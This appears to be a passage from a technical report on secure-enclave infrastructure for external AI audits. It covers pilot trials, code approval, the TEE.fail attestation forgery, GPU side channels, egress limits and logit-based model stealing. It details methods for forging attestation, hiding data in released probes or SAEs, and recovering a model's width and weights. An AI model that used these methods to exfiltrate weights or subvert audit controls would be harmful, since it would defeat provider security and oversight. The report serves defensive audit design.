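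### The Gemini pilot

The most advanced public trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the trial in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), and Trask and colleagues give the technical details. One outside evaluator, the AI auditing institute AVERI, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

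The model ran on one H100 in Google's Confidential Space, with Intel's TDX protecting the virtual machine. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, managed the code, the approvals and the secret data. Google sent the uncompressed weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted its prompts and decrypted the model's answers itself.

Both parties approve the code before it runs, but PySyft lets each hide sensitive parts of its own code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list could include adding two matrices, for example, but not opening a network connection. In principle, the other party can then be confident that the hidden code won't send data out, even without knowing how the code works.

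In the pilot, the evaluators could not inspect all of the code or restrict it to the approved list, because Gemini's software contained proprietary functions that Google considered too difficult to replace for the project. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its measurement, because the build requires private signing keys. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process, but this is weaker than letting anyone repeat the build. Google owned the model and ran the machine, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report.

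Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps. They don't describe any comparison between the weights in the enclave and the model that customers use, so the pilot provides little evidence about the third claim. They cite a 2023 NVIDIA article for the slowdown of less than 5 percent and report no measurement of their own.

The pilot is still good evidence that a large AI company will put a proprietary model in an enclave for outsiders to test. It is weaker evidence that an evaluator can verify the arrangement without trusting the company. The account also comes from the participants, since staff from Google, OpenMined and both evaluators helped write the paper.

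### Earlier trials and training outside audits

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial. OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute to test GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset, using an H100 on Microsoft's cloud. Writing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Data transfer and computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

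In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) treat the trial as proof that a government body and an AI company can jointly control an evaluation. That seems fair for the approval process, but neither side put a real secret at risk. Beers and Toner also say that future systems could protect against swapping the audited model for an unaudited one.

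Schnabl and colleagues' prototype links the model more tightly to the result but uses weaker hardware. It ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the CPU in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU.

The reported cost is 21.7 times that of the GPU, but the reported prices suggest that this figure is for the CPU without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the CPU, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU, so these figures don't indicate what a GPU enclave would cost.

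No public audit pilot has trained anything in an enclave, but some companies have trained models in enclaves for other purposes. Workshop Labs fine-tunes open models on its customers' private data, using several GPUs inside enclaves, according to its supplier Tinfoil (2026). The data enters the enclave encrypted and the finished weights stay there. Oasis' *Verifiable AI* describes fine-tuning an open model in an enclave with one H100 and publishing a record of the model's origin on a blockchain.

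These examples show that standard fine-tuning software can run in GPU enclaves outside speed tests. Neither involves a provider with secret weights and an auditor with secret methods, so they don't show whether two organisations wary of each other could agree on training code and later changes to it.

### Approving code that changes every day

Researchers rarely write correct training code the first time. If the code is part of the measured software, both parties have to approve every fix, and the enclave then has to restart and reload the model.

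The computing takes minutes, but the human review could take much longer. At the pace of the 2024 trial, which used a very simple test, 30 revisions would require more than 13 hours of joint calls. If each review took one working day, 30 revisions would take six weeks, longer than the 20 business days in the European code of practice. Trask and colleagues also found that legal agreements and code review delayed their Gemini pilot more than computing did.

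There are three main ways to handle the changes:

| Method | What happens when the code changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure and approve every version | New measurement, review and restart | Slow |
| Use a fixed program that runs jointly signed scripts | Review and two new signatures | Reviewers still have to read every script |
| Use a fixed training program with adjustable settings | No new approval for changes within the agreed settings | The auditor can't try new methods |

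*Auditor in a box* uses the second method. Both parties sign a "plan" containing the exact Python code and AI prompts, and a program with a fixed measurement runs it. This avoids rebuilding the software, but someone still has to understand each plan. The working prototype is also far from secure, because one person can sign in as both parties.

The third method is the most practical for a short audit. The settings for a probing sweep might include the layers, token positions, labels and penalty on large weights. For an SAE, they would include the number of latents, the number active at once and the learning rate. Confidential Space already supports part of this method. Google Cloud's *Launch policies* explains how a program's author can decide which launch settings an operator may change, and the signed token then lists the values used.

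The program has to limit those settings strictly, because a setting that accepts a formula or the name of a Python function is a way to submit code. Numbers should have fixed ranges, and other choices should come from a list.

The auditor may also want to hide some settings from the provider, such as a label that reveals what a probe is looking for. Command-line settings appear in Confidential Space's token, so the auditor should send secret ones through its encrypted channel. The training record can include a hash of them, but the program should add a long random number before hashing. Otherwise, the provider could find out which of 80 layers the auditor chose by hashing all 80 possibilities.

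PySyft's approved-list approach could allow somewhat more freedom, but it is harder to use for training than for benchmarks. Training code has to save checkpoints and exchange data between GPUs, which require the kind of input and output the list is meant to block. The provider could offer approved functions for these tasks that encrypt every file and send data only to GPUs in the same enclave.

The auditor can make most of the daily changes before the audit begins by developing and debugging the training program on an open model. The provider can then review a finished version. Some bugs will appear only with the real model, because its layers have different names or it needs more memory. The auditor could catch many of these with a mock model that has the same interface, like those in PySyft. The parties could then reserve a few reviews for the remaining problems and agree in advance how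 quickly the provider must respond.

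## Physical attacks and side channels

An attacker can get secrets out of an enclave by recovering the keys that protect it, by reading data where it is unencrypted, or by inferring them from what encryption leaves visible, such as timing, sizes and power use. Key recovery is the most serious because it can expose the weights and all of the auditor's data. Timing usually reveals facts about the model or the job, such as the model's size or the length of its replies.

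| Attack | Access needed | What it can yield | Vendors' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering keys | The server's memory modules and operating system | Forged attestation reports, and with them the weights and test data | Intel and AMD call it out of scope |
| Reading an unencrypted link | The wiring between GPUs | Weights, activations or gradients | NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode on Hopper assumes nobody taps the wires |
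| Inferring from timing, sizes or power | Software on the host or on a neighbouring GPU, or a power meter | Model size, reply lengths, type of job | NVIDIA does not consider one recent finding a security issue |

### TEE.fail

The most damaging published attack is TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed in October 2025. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes placing a small circuit board between a server's processor and one of its memory modules to record the encrypted traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, compared with an estimate of about $170,000 in earlier work. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system (Schneier 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*), but whoever hosts the machine already does.

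On an Intel server with up-to-date firmware, the team recovered the key that certifies the machine's attestation keys. They could then sign a report that any software they chose was running in an enclave, and Intel's verification gave the report the highest trust rating.

The attack defeated NVIDIA's attestation without extracting any NVIDIA keys. Chuang and colleagues presented a forged CPU report together with a genuine GPU report from a different computer, and two applications passed the check while running with no enclave protection. This worked because only software in the confidential virtual machine checks which GPU is attached, and an attacker can forge a CPU report to make it look as if that software is running.

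In an audit, an attacker could send the forged report to the provider's key server, which would release the key to the weights. If the attacker also had a copy of the encrypted weights, they could then decrypt them on an ordinary computer. Unless the key server accepts only particular machines, the attacker doesn't need access to the one running the audit. They could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to forge a report for an audit in a guarded data centre.

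On AMD, the team recovered signing keys from a standard encryption library running inside a confidential virtual machine, but did not forge AMD's attestation. This could still compromise an audit, because an attacker who recovers the enclave's own private key can impersonate it.

### Why repeated data reveals keys

Server processors encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which in simplified form is:

> C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

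In the formula, P is a 16-byte block of data, C is its ciphertext, E is encryption with the machine's secret key, and T is a mask derived from the block's address. The key and the mask don't change over time, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The encryption between the CPU and the GPU doesn't have this weakness, because its counter advances with every message.

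An observer can't decrypt the memory but can recognise repeated values. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes building a dictionary that maps ciphertext to plaintext, which works for data with few possible values. Signing software produces such data when it uses a few bits of a secret number to choose each entry it reads from a small table. An observer who recognises the entries learns those bits and can eventually calculate the signing key.

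Model weights are a poor target for a dictionary attack because each 16-byte block holds eight bf16 weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list. An attacker would therefore try to steal the keys and use them to get the weights.

Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers used encryption that varied with each write, but they covered at most 512 megabytes. The server version covers up to a terabyte. Varying the encryption requires storing a counter or similar value for every block of memory. At 8 bytes for each 64-byte block, a terabyte would need another 125 gigabytes for counters, and fetching them would slow the machine down.

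### The response from Intel and AMD

Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and says that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also calls physical attacks out of scope and says it plans no mitigations.

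The two companies expect servers to sit in data centres whose operators keep attackers away from the hardware. Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. The companies' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud operator to guard the hardware, but it doesn't help an auditor whose test runs in the provider's own building.

It also undermines the stricter threat model of NVIDIA's single-GPU mode, because the GPU relies on a confidential virtual machine that Intel and AMD don't promise to protect against a tap on the memory wires.

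Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Software can protect a few especially sensitive values by storing a changing counter beside each one, so that the ciphertext doesn't repeat, but this takes extra memory. Anyone considering a newer processor should ask the manufacturer whether repeated data still produces repeated ciphertext.

Software-only attacks are easier to fix. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers since 2022 on flaws in Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, and say that mitigating them requires firmware and microcode updates. A key server should therefore refuse to release keys to a machine with outdated firmware.

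### Data an attacker could read directly

Gu and colleagues note that an attacker on the unencrypted links between Hopper GPUs might be able to change the data as well as read it. Tampering could make a probe fail or a fine-tuned model look harmless, and the attestation report would still be valid.

None of the research described here tapped NVLink. But Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed neural networks by monitoring PCIe and memory traffic before confidential mode encrypted it, so a provider should take the risk to its weights seriously.

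Gu and colleagues also looked for leaks within confidential mode, using one H100. Besides the readable command metadata described earlier, they found a weakness in how the driver wipes freed GPU memory. The driver signs the wiping commands but doesn't encrypt them, and nothing protects the completion signal. A host can therefore see when wiping happens and might be able to fake that signal. A full GPU reset still wipes the memory, so the parties should require one at the end of an audit instead of relying on that signal.

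The team reported its findings to NVIDIA, but the paper doesn't include a response. The team tested drivers from the 550 and 570 series, so later versions may behave differently.

### Timing in confidential mode

Gu and colleagues also timed 4,394 transfers between the CPU and the GSP, the small processor that manages the GPU. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so a host that monitors the command channel could sometimes infer a transfer's size.

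This is a real side channel in confidential mode, but probably a minor one for an audit. The transfers were small control messages, not batches of text or model weights. Gu and colleagues recommend making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays. They could not test the closed-source software that handles most of a training program's data.

### Two GPU side channels from late 2026

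Two more recent papers report larger leaks, but neither tested confidential mode.

In October 2026, *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh) demonstrated an attack on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU. The attacker and victim used separate partitions of the same GPU. The attacker repeatedly caused memory pages to move from the CPU to the GPU and timed the moves. The victim's activity delayed these moves because both partitions shared a driver.

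The attacker used the pattern of delays to identify which of 20 small language models the victim was running, with about 94 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72 percent when the attacker trained its classifier on one cloud service and used it on another. In a test with 20 prompts, the attacker also estimated how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6.

NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers don't share NVLink. The team replies that the attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection. However, confidential mode doesn't allow this kind of GPU partitioning, and the enclave runs its own driver, so the attack as described shouldn't work against an audit running in the enclave.

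*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only another GPU in the same server. In its tests, the victim and the attacker used separate RTX GPUs. When the victim's GPU wrote to CPU memory, the attacker's own reads of that memory slowed down slightly. The length of the slowdown revealed how long the victim's replies were, with a rank correlation of 0.99 when the attacker could separate one request from the next. With three larger models, the whole attack worked in six of nine attempts. The attacker could also detect refusals from some models, because their refusals were shorter than their answers.

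The attack needs sustained GPU-to-CPU traffic above roughly 2 gigabytes per second. It revealed nothing when a standard vLLM setup stored some of its data in CPU memory, because that traffic came in short bursts. Song and colleagues say sustained traffic is normal during large checkpoint writes, so a training run could be more exposed than a benchmark.

Confidential mode may reduce this leak by accident. The signal depended on how many different memory pages the victim's GPU wrote to, and levelled off at about 24 mebibytes. Transfers through a bounce buffer produced no signal. Confidential mode also uses a bounce buffer, which was only about 517 kilobytes in the test by Asad and Grunseid. The planned switch to direct device assignment would remove that buffer and might bring the signal back. Both conclusions are inferences and need testing before anyone relies on them.

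An auditor can avoid the problem by renting the whole server, so that no other customer can use its GPUs. Song and colleagues also found that the signal nearly disappeared when the two GPUs used separate memory controllers. They plan to notify hardware and cloud vendors, but report no response yet.

Both papers also tested deliberate signalling, in which a program inside one environment sends data to a partner outside it. Song and colleagues reliably sent 20 bits per second, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent about 8,500. The 140 gigabytes of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 1,800 years to leak at the slower rate and about 4 years at the faster one, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only 13 seconds even at the slower rate. If a similar channel exists in confidential mode, the program that handles the weights' encryption key must keep that key away from the auditor's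 code.

### What a training run could reveal

None of these studies observed training in confidential mode, so the risks below are inferred from how training works.

A training run repeats nearly the same operations thousands of times, which lets an observer average out random noise:

> noise in the average = noise in one measurement ÷ √n

Here n is the number of independent measurements. If a signal is a tenth as large as the noise in one step, it will be ten times as large as the noise in an average over 10,000 steps. Averaging helps an observer learn things that stay the same throughout the run, such as the number of layers. It doesn't help much with one-time events, such as the processing of a single training example. It also doesn't remove slow changes in the machine. Song and colleagues saw their baseline drift by 250 to 400 nanoseconds in a minute, much more than the signal they were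 looking for.

Traffic between GPUs could reveal the model's dimensions even when it is encrypted. In a common form of tensor parallelism, the GPUs exchange activations four times per layer in each training step, so an 80-layer model makes 320 exchanges per step. If each exchange carries 537 megabytes for a batch of 32,768 tokens, an observer who knows the batch size can calculate that the model is 8,192 numbers wide. An attacker would need to tap the links to measure this traffic directly. Total power use might reveal the same information less precisely, because GPUs draw different amounts of power when they compute and when they wait.

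The host can learn some things without special equipment. An encrypted file is about as large as the original, so the host can roughly estimate the model's parameter count from the size of the weights file or of a full training checkpoint. Padding the encrypted weights to one terabyte would make the files of all models with up to 500 billion parameters in the same format equally large, though the number of GPUs would still give a rough upper limit on the model's size.

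The auditor's choices may leak too. If an SAE run stops the model at the chosen layer to save time, a host that knows how long the full model takes can estimate which layer the auditor picked. Text generation may reveal more, because the program usually copies each new token back to the CPU. A host that can see those encrypted copies in shared memory could count them to learn the length of each reply, and from that guess which requests the model refused.

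The parties can hide much of this by using fixed batch sizes, sending results in groups and running the same number of layers every time. Each measure wastes some compute, so they should first decide which facts need to stay secret. For example, a provider that hosts the audit already knows its model's size, but the auditor may still want to hide which layer it is studying.

### If the provider hosts the audit

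The provider's weights are no more exposed than before, but the provider could use a key-recovery attack to read the auditor's tests or fabricate the results.

The safeguards inside the enclave can't protect against a forged report. The provider could run a different program, enter the hash of the approved model, and sign a training record for a run that never happened. The equipment costs almost nothing compared with an AI company's budget. The main deterrent would be the scandal if an employee exposed the fraud.

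Opening the server would help, because the auditor should be able to see a device attached to its memory. But an attacker who extracted the key a month earlier could have since removed the device. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves, suggests part of a solution. It explains that a factory reset gives an Intel machine a new identity. In principle, the auditor could inspect the server, watch the reset, record the new identity and seal the case. The auditor's key server would then accept only that identity, and the auditor would check the seal at the end of the audit.

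Repeating part of the audit elsewhere is a stronger check on the result. If two independent hosts run the same test, both would have to cheat in the same way to hide a problem. But according to the same essay, each additional host is another place from which the secret can leak. A provider is therefore more likely to accept repeating a small part of the test at a cloud company than running a second full audit there.

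### If the auditor hosts the audit

The security of the weights now depends on the auditor's honesty and the locks on its server room. Estimates of how long the TEE.fail attack takes range from three minutes, in the account Schneier quotes, to about 15 minutes, in the Ritual employee's essay. A dishonest employee or a burglar could carry it out in many offices, and the provider might never find out.

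Inspection helps less here, because the auditor has the machine for the whole audit and the provider's inspectors visit only occasionally. Until processors can resist this kind of attack, it is best for auditors to host only open models.

### If a cloud company hosts the audit

Both sides now rely on the cloud company's physical security, which is usually far better than an auditor's. The essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An attacker there would have to bring in equipment, attach it to the right server and collect the data without a colleague reporting it.

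An insider could also attack more quietly through software. A host gives each virtual machine configuration data called ACPI tables, which can contain code that the guest's operating system runs with access to private memory. According to the essay, Edgeless Systems reproduced such an attack on an AMD server, and Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values for customers to check the tables against. The parties should ask the host how it measures these tables, or use software that blocks the tables' code from accessing private memory.

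A government could also secretly order a cloud company to cooperate. The essay's main example is the US national security letter, which requires the recipient to hand over records and keep the demand secret. These letters cover only limited kinds of records, so an order to tamper with a running enclave would need another legal basis. The possibility of a secret order probably adds little risk for a US provider, because the same government could approach it directly. It matters more to a foreign auditor, especially a government institute with classified tests.

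### Proving where the machine is

Guards protect an audit only if the enclave is in the guarded building, and an ordinary Intel report doesn't show where the enclave is. According to the essay, someone could run Google's published firmware on a server in a basement and produce a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. With the TEE.fail attack, that person could also forge the rest of the report.

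Several methods tie a report to a location or an owner:

- Microsoft's Azure adds a certificate showing that the virtual machine runs in its cloud, though customers can't fully verify the Microsoft software underneath.
- Google's signed token for Confidential Space can show that a program runs in Google's cloud, but it is little help when Google is also the provider, as in the Gemini pilot.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets any operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The essay, written in 2026, says that the tools for using it had not yet shipped and that AMD had announced no equivalent.
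- Proof of Cloud relies on people who verify that particular hardware is under a particular company's control. At the time of the essay, it had no searchable public register.

Some operators already combine location requirements with other restrictions. Flashbots, whose BuilderNet system runs blockchain software in enclaves, says it requires BuilderNet operators to use approved clouds and checks network addresses as well as attestation reports.

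For a single audit, the parties can use a list of approved processors, a simpler method that Chuang and colleagues also describe. The cloud company would identify the server's processor before the audit, and both key servers would reject every other machine. An attacker then couldn't use a key from a server bought elsewhere, and would have to attack the listed machine inside the data centre. The list is only as reliable as the cloud company's statement about where that processor is, so a provider with especially valuable weights may want to send someone to check.

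## What the auditor can see and take away

Encryption stops outsiders from reading an enclave's memory, but it doesn't limit what the approved code sends out. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists data logging by the application among the things confidential computing does not prevent. If both parties approve a training program that copies the weights into its log file, the weights will leave the enclave with the log.

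Egress control consists of the rules, and the software enforcing them, that determine what may leave the trusted execution environment. It has to deal with genuine results that reveal more than the provider intended, and with results that a malicious program has built to carry hidden data. A careful reviewer can often spot the first kind. Hidden data is harder to catch because the last few digits of a score look random whether or not they encode something.

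Small results can also reveal a lot when combined. Trask and colleagues explain joint computation with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their balances. An enclave can read both balances and output only the answer. One answer reveals little, but if one millionaire could repeat the comparison with made-up balances, about 30 answers would be enough to identify the other's exact fortune from a billion possibilities. Egress rules therefore have to cover the total output of an audit as well as each release.

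### What each artifact reveals

The table uses the 70-billion-parameter example, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes.

| Artifact | Size | Compared with the weights | What it reveals | Form in which it could leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | A few bytes | Negligible | The finding | A rounded number |
| One probe | 32 KB | One four-millionth | The model's width and one direction in its activations | Accuracy on held-out texts |
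| 8,000 probes | 262 MB | 0.2% | The width, the number of layers and where 20 properties appear | A table of accuracies |
| Rank-16 adapter | 0.4 GB | 0.3% | The shapes of the adapted matrices, and perhaps how to remove refusals | Test scores and a hash of the file |
| SAE with 131,072 latents | 4.3 GB | 3% | The width and a catalogue of what one layer represents | Reconstruction error and references to passages |
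| Activations from one layer, a billion tokens | 16.4 TB | 117 times as large | The width, and examples for training an imitation | None |
| Fully fine-tuned copy | 140 GB | The same size | Nearly everything about the model | Test scores |

An artifact's size is a poor guide to its sensitivity. A probe is tiny, but anyone who opens the file can count its 8,192 numbers and learn the model's width, which the provider may want to keep secret. An adapter is useless without the original model, but it would save time for a thief who had the weights and wanted to remove the safeguards.

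Size matters much more for hidden data. At four bits per weight, a compressed copy of the model is 35 gigabytes, which would fit in nine files the size of this SAE. The enclave can catch a crude attempt by checking that the file still works as an SAE. A subtler program could hide the data in only the last 2 of the 16 bits in each number, which would probably have little effect on the SAE. Each file would then carry about 0.5 gigabytes of the model, so a thief would need 65 files. A provider could therefore reasonably let an auditor take one SAE but limit the total number taken.

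### Recovering a model from its outputs

Even ordinary outputs can disclose parts of a model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed how to recover a model's width and final layer from the scores it gives to possible next tokens. These scores, called logits, come from one multiplication:

> z = W × g

Here g is the model's final activation, a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. W is the final weight matrix, and z holds one logit for each token in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, far more than h. Each z is computed from only h numbers, so at most h z vectors can be linearly independent, however many prompts the attacker tries.

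The attacker therefore collects the list of logits for each of more than h prompts and counts how many of the lists are linearly independent. For a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, this gave the correct width of 8,192, plus or minus two. The same calculation recovers W, apart from a change of coordinates.

Commercial APIs did not return complete lists of logits, so Carlini and colleagues reconstructed them from the limited information the APIs did return. They recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, and the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

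In an audit, the attack would need a fairly large release. The attacker can use a subset of the vocabulary, as long as it contains more tokens than the model's width. For a width of 8,192, about 8,200 prompts with 8,200 logits each would be enough, which comes to 134 megabytes at two bytes per logit. An auditor could have a legitimate reason to request such a file.

Adding noise to a model's logits helps protect its weights but not its width. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) repeated the attack on a toy model of width 64, adding increasing amounts of noise to the logits. The error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack found the right width every time, even when the noise was about as large as the logits.

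Khilar also explains why the attack is hard to extend to deeper layers. Different layers can produce identical outputs, so an attacker can't tell from the outputs which one the model uses. In the toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output.

This should not reassure a provider much if the auditor can take activations away. If the auditor's code records the inputs and outputs of an 8,192-by-8,192 weight matrix, 8,192 independent input-output pairs are enough to calculate every weight. Those pairs take up 268 megabytes, compared with 134 for the matrix itself. Most hooks, however, record the output of a whole layer. A layer includes steps that simple algebra can't undo, so an attacker would have to train an imitation of it instead. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) ranks recovering weights or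 architecture among the most technically challenging kinds of extraction.

An auditor's program can find the width much more easily, because it runs alongside the weights and can print the number. A limit on output size won't prevent this, since the width is only four digits long. The parties have to prevent it by reviewing the code and restricting what it can output.

### What each control costs

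Under the safest rule, every artifact stays inside the enclave and only scores leave. Other researchers then can't examine the probe or SAE behind a finding, or try it on new text. Sealing the artifacts instead of deleting them would reduce this problem, because a second auditor could open them later in a new enclave, as long as both halves of the key still exist.

A cap on total bytes is the best protection against theft of the weights. At 1 megabyte a day, copying out all 140 gigabytes would take 383 years, and the compressed copy would take 96. Tlaie and Farrell recommend bandwidth limits and logs that nobody can alter. The cap should carry over from one audit to the next, because Hurel and colleagues warn that long-term access lets someone extract information gradually. The cap doesn't protect the 32-byte key to the encrypted weights, which is another reason to keep that key away from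 the auditor's code.

A byte cap would rule out releasing most raw activations. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), the activations for one 96-token answer from a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 took up about 25 megabytes. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the activations for an answer of the same length would take up 126 megabytes.

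The auditor has to read the passages that activate each SAE latent, but already has the text, so the enclave only needs to release the passages' positions. Four bytes are enough to identify any one of a billion tokens, so 20 positions for each of 131,072 latents come to about 10 megabytes. Releasing the passages themselves, at 400 bytes each, would take about a gigabyte.

Rounding a probe's accuracy to the nearest whole percent often loses little information. With 200 held-out texts, the accuracy is already uncertain by up to 3.5 percentage points. With 10,000 texts, the uncertainty falls to half a point, and rounding starts to hide real differences between layers. Tlaie and Farrell also suggest adding noise to released metrics. The program then has to give the same answer whenever the auditor repeats a question, because with fresh noise each time, the auditor could average 100 answers and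 remove nine-tenths of the noise.

A fixed format prevents a program from adding comments or other unexpected content, but the program could still hide a message in the permitted values. For example, the output of a probing sweep could be a table of 8,000 whole-number percentages. A dishonest program could choose false percentages that encode a message of up to 6.7 kilobytes, enough for about 200 encryption keys, so someone still has to check that the code calculates real scores. A fixed format also works badly for open-ended research, where the most important finding may be one that nobody thought to include in the table.

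Human review works best on small, readable outputs. A reviewer can notice a layer's dimensions in an error message, but can't inspect the 2.1 billion numbers in an SAE. A reviewer who works for the provider may also learn from the output what the auditor is testing.

Delayed release holds all results until the end of the audit. This prevents a dishonest auditor from using each answer to design a better extraction attempt, but it also makes honest audits harder because auditors need each answer to plan the next experiment. Urgent findings need an exception. Hurel and colleagues propose contracts that require an evaluator to tell the developer about dangerous dual-use capabilities within a set number of hours.

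### Pour Demain's design

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes Pour Demain's design, which combines several of these controls in three main parts. The enclave protects the model. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the auditor a standard set of measurements, such as activations and input gradients, without showing it the weights. An egress pipeline then limits how much information the auditor can extract from those measurements.

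The design also has three deployment arrangements, which divide trust among the parties differently so that more providers will agree to take part. In any arrangement, who runs the egress pipeline matters a great deal, because a provider running it could withhold a damaging result and an auditor running it could approve its own exports.

Only some of this exists. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that Pour Demain has run the GLM-5.1 test and demonstrated the layer that controls access and governance. The standard interface is still only a design, and the proposal calls for a pilot facility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a similar gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has implemented.

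None of the measurements that McCann-Sayles and Verma list involves training. For a training audit, the interface would need a way to pass activations straight to a training program inside the enclave. The egress pipeline would then handle a few megabytes of results instead of terabytes of activations. The claim that the interface hides the weights also needs testing, because an auditor who could export enough activations might infer some of the weights from them.

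### Debugging from outside

Much of what an auditor normally watches during training is also an output. A loss curve shows how the error changes over training. For an SAE trained on 500 million tokens, with 4,096 activations per step, the curve has about 122,000 points and takes half a megabyte. It reveals little about the model, so the parties can usually release it.

Error messages are riskier because when a matrix multiplication fails, PyTorch normally prints the shapes of both matrices, which can include the model's width. A failed run can reveal information even without a message. If a program can be written to crash at any of 100,000 steps, the timing of the crash can convey about 16 bits.

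The program could instead return an error code from a fixed list and split the full message between two encrypted logs. The provider's engineers would read the log with details of the model, and the auditor would read the one with details of its own data. They could then solve most problems together without either side seeing the other's secrets. This takes longer than reading an ordinary error message but is much better than guessing the cause.

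The auditor also can't log in to the enclave. Trask and colleagues say an enclave for this purpose must run an operating system with remote login, keyboard, mouse and screen disabled. The auditor therefore can't attach a debugger to a stalled program or inspect its memory after a crash. Any diagnostic information has to come from code that both parties approved beforehand.

Confidential mode makes performance problems harder to diagnose. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, still runs but doesn't trace GPU operations, because the trace could leak protected data. CUDA's event timers are unreliable and sometimes return negative times. NVIDIA restricts precise timing to prevent side channels.

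Some software uses these timers to choose the fastest version of an operation, so it may choose badly in confidential mode. An auditor should make these choices on an ordinary machine of the same type and hard-code them. Inside the enclave, the auditor can still measure how long a whole step takes. The auditor can also trace the CPU's system calls, but timing each command to the GPU requires a debug mode that slows the run.

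Failed jobs can also distort later measurements. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier programs sometimes left a GPU running slowly even though it showed full utilization. In one early test, they measured a 16 percent slowdown for a workload whose true slowdown was 2 percent. Rebooting fixed the problem, but rebooting during an audit also requires repeating attestation and reloading the model.

### One week of SAE training

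In one example, an auditor has five days to train an SAE on one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model. Each full run takes about 7 hours on eight GPUs and covers 500 million tokens. The parties have already approved a program with adjustable settings, so changing a setting needs no new code review. The initial settings cause three problems: the batch is too large for the available memory, the learning rate is too high, and most of the latents never activate.

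Under the strict rule, the provider reviews one results sheet each evening and releases at most 10 kilobytes. Under the loose rule, software immediately releases loss curves, error codes and references to passages, up to 100 megabytes a day.

| Day | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The run stops within minutes. The auditor finds out in the evening. | The auditor fixes all three settings by the afternoon and starts a full run. |
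| Tuesday | A full run fails because of the learning rate. | The auditor reads passages for hundreds of latents. |
| Wednesday | A full run leaves most latents inactive. | The auditor tests suspicious latents on new prompts. |
| Thursday | A full run succeeds. | The auditor trains an SAE on a second layer. |
| Friday | The auditor receives references for 125 latents and has no time to follow them up. | The auditor compares the layers and repeats the main tests. |

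Over the week, the auditor can take away at most 50 kilobytes under the strict rule and up to 500 megabytes under the loose rule. Under the loose rule, the auditor needs only about 23 megabytes, of which 21 are references to 20 passages for every latent in both SAEs and about 2 are loss curves. This total is less than 0.02 percent of the size of the weights.

Most of the lost time under the strict rule comes from waiting until the evening. A sensible compromise would be to release numbers in fixed formats immediately, up to 25 megabytes for the week, and keep human review for anything containing text. This would give the auditor about three more days of research in exchange for the provider accepting a slightly higher risk of hidden data.

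### Who decides what leaves

Providers have good reasons to want control over releases. Hurel and colleagues, whose study Google supported, rate evaluation data and results as a high risk for accidental exposure, since results can reveal a model's known weaknesses. They also recommend that contracts strictly ban "distillation-style" data logging, the mass recording of outputs that someone could use to train a copy of the model. Training an SAE requires recording activations on a huge scale, so such a contract would need an exception for recordings that never leave the enclave.

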